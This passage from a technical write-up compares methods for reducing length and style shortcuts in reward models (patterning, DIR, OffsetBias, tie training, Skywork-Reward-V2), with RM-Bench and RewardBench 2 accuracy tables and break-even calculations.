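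They then set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. Overall Hard accuracy still rose by 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. Most of the lost accuracy in this category was therefore not necessary for debiasing. This is also the clearest case so far of lost training signal, which was hard to separate from the loss of a useful cue in the NLI experiments. These pairs train the model to favor answering harmless questions, and the method gave them less weight largely because the answers were long.

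The finer target avoided this problem without manual repair, but it gave negative weights to 18.1% of all pairs, compared with 5.3% for the main target. Training on so many swapped labels may explain why it lowered scores on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues also used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, and those results support this explanation.

| Change (points) | Main target: Hard | Main target: RewardBench 2 | Finer target: Hard | Finer target: RewardBench 2 |
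|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

With the finer target, Llama lost as much on RewardBench 2 as Gemma 2 9B but gained hardly anything on Hard. If a weaker style preference lowered the RewardBench 2 score, Llama's score should have fallen much less. The altered training data is a likelier cause. Patterning also reduced the weight of Magpie Ultra, a part of the Skywork data that mostly helped on all three splits, because it helped most on Easy.

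Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, but because of the transfer, the other models in the Gemma family needed only the retraining.

### Break-even shares

The next table applies the changes on Easy and Hard to WebGPT and RLCD, as in the earlier comparison of corrections made after training.

| Method and model | Loss on Easy | Gain on Hard | Break-even share (%) | Overall change, WebGPT | Overall change, RLCD |
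|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, from strength 1 to 10 | 14.1 | 16.5 | 54.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| DIR for length, phrase in 40% of pairs | 0.4 | 4.4 | 91.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| DIR for length, phrase in 80% of pairs | 1.0 | 7.2 | 87.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Patterning, main target, Gemma 2 9B | 14.0 | 14.2 | 50.4 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| Patterning, finer target, Gemma 2 9B | 5.6 | 10.2 | 64.6 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Patterning, finer target, Gemma 2 27B | 1.1 | 6.7 | 85.9 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
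| Patterning, finer target, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 1.9 | 32.8 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

The main patterning target gives a net gain only if no more than half the pairs are agreeing, but more than half were in every dataset that Singhal and colleagues measured. The finer target breaks even at about 65%, which is higher than the share in any of those datasets. Neither figure includes the loss on RewardBench 2, which was three times as large for the finer target. The mild versions of DIR have the highest break-even shares, but their losses on Easy are so small that another training run could change those shares considerably.

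### Adding preference pairs

Other methods add new preference pairs instead of changing what the model learns from the old ones. OffsetBias is a set of pairs built to counter style shortcuts, and it is already part of the Skywork data. Patterning gave the OffsetBias pairs more weight than average, and in four of the five RM-Bench categories these pairs tended to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. This is some independent evidence that they work as intended. A reward model trained with OffsetBias scored 83.9% on Easy, 73.2% on Normal and 56.9% on Hard, but there is no comparison with the same model trained on other data, so these scores don't show how much the pairs helped or hurt.

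RRM uses a causal analysis to add pairs that balance the training data, and CROME adds synthetic counterfactual answers. Wang and colleagues note that the CROME paper includes no test on RM-Bench, so CROME has no Easy or Hard scores to compare with those above.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a shortcut. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, and the scores differ by t, the loss is

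L = −½ log sigmoid(t) − ½ log sigmoid(−t)

This is lowest at t = 0. Because the content is equally good, only the shortcut can separate the scores, so training pushes its weight towards zero. Wang and colleagues report that Moya's group proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that ties reduce reliance on the shortcut without weakening what the model learns about content. That would avoid the kind of damage that patterning did to the refusal pairs, but not a loss on ordinary pairs if raters really favour the shortcut feature.

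The largest improvements on RM-Bench came from training on far more data. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of reward models trained on 26 million pairs, which people and AI models selected from a pool of 40 million.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
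| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The Llama version beat the first Skywork model, also built on Llama 8B, on all three splits, and by nearly 40 points on Hard. Among the Qwen versions, Hard accuracy rose by 15 points from the smallest model to the largest, while Easy accuracy barely changed. Models that judge content better have fewer close decisions that style could change, and they can improve on pairs where style and content favor different responses without getting worse on pairs where both favor the same one. Model size doesn't explain all the differences, since the Llama version scored nine points higher on Normal than the Qwen version of the same size.
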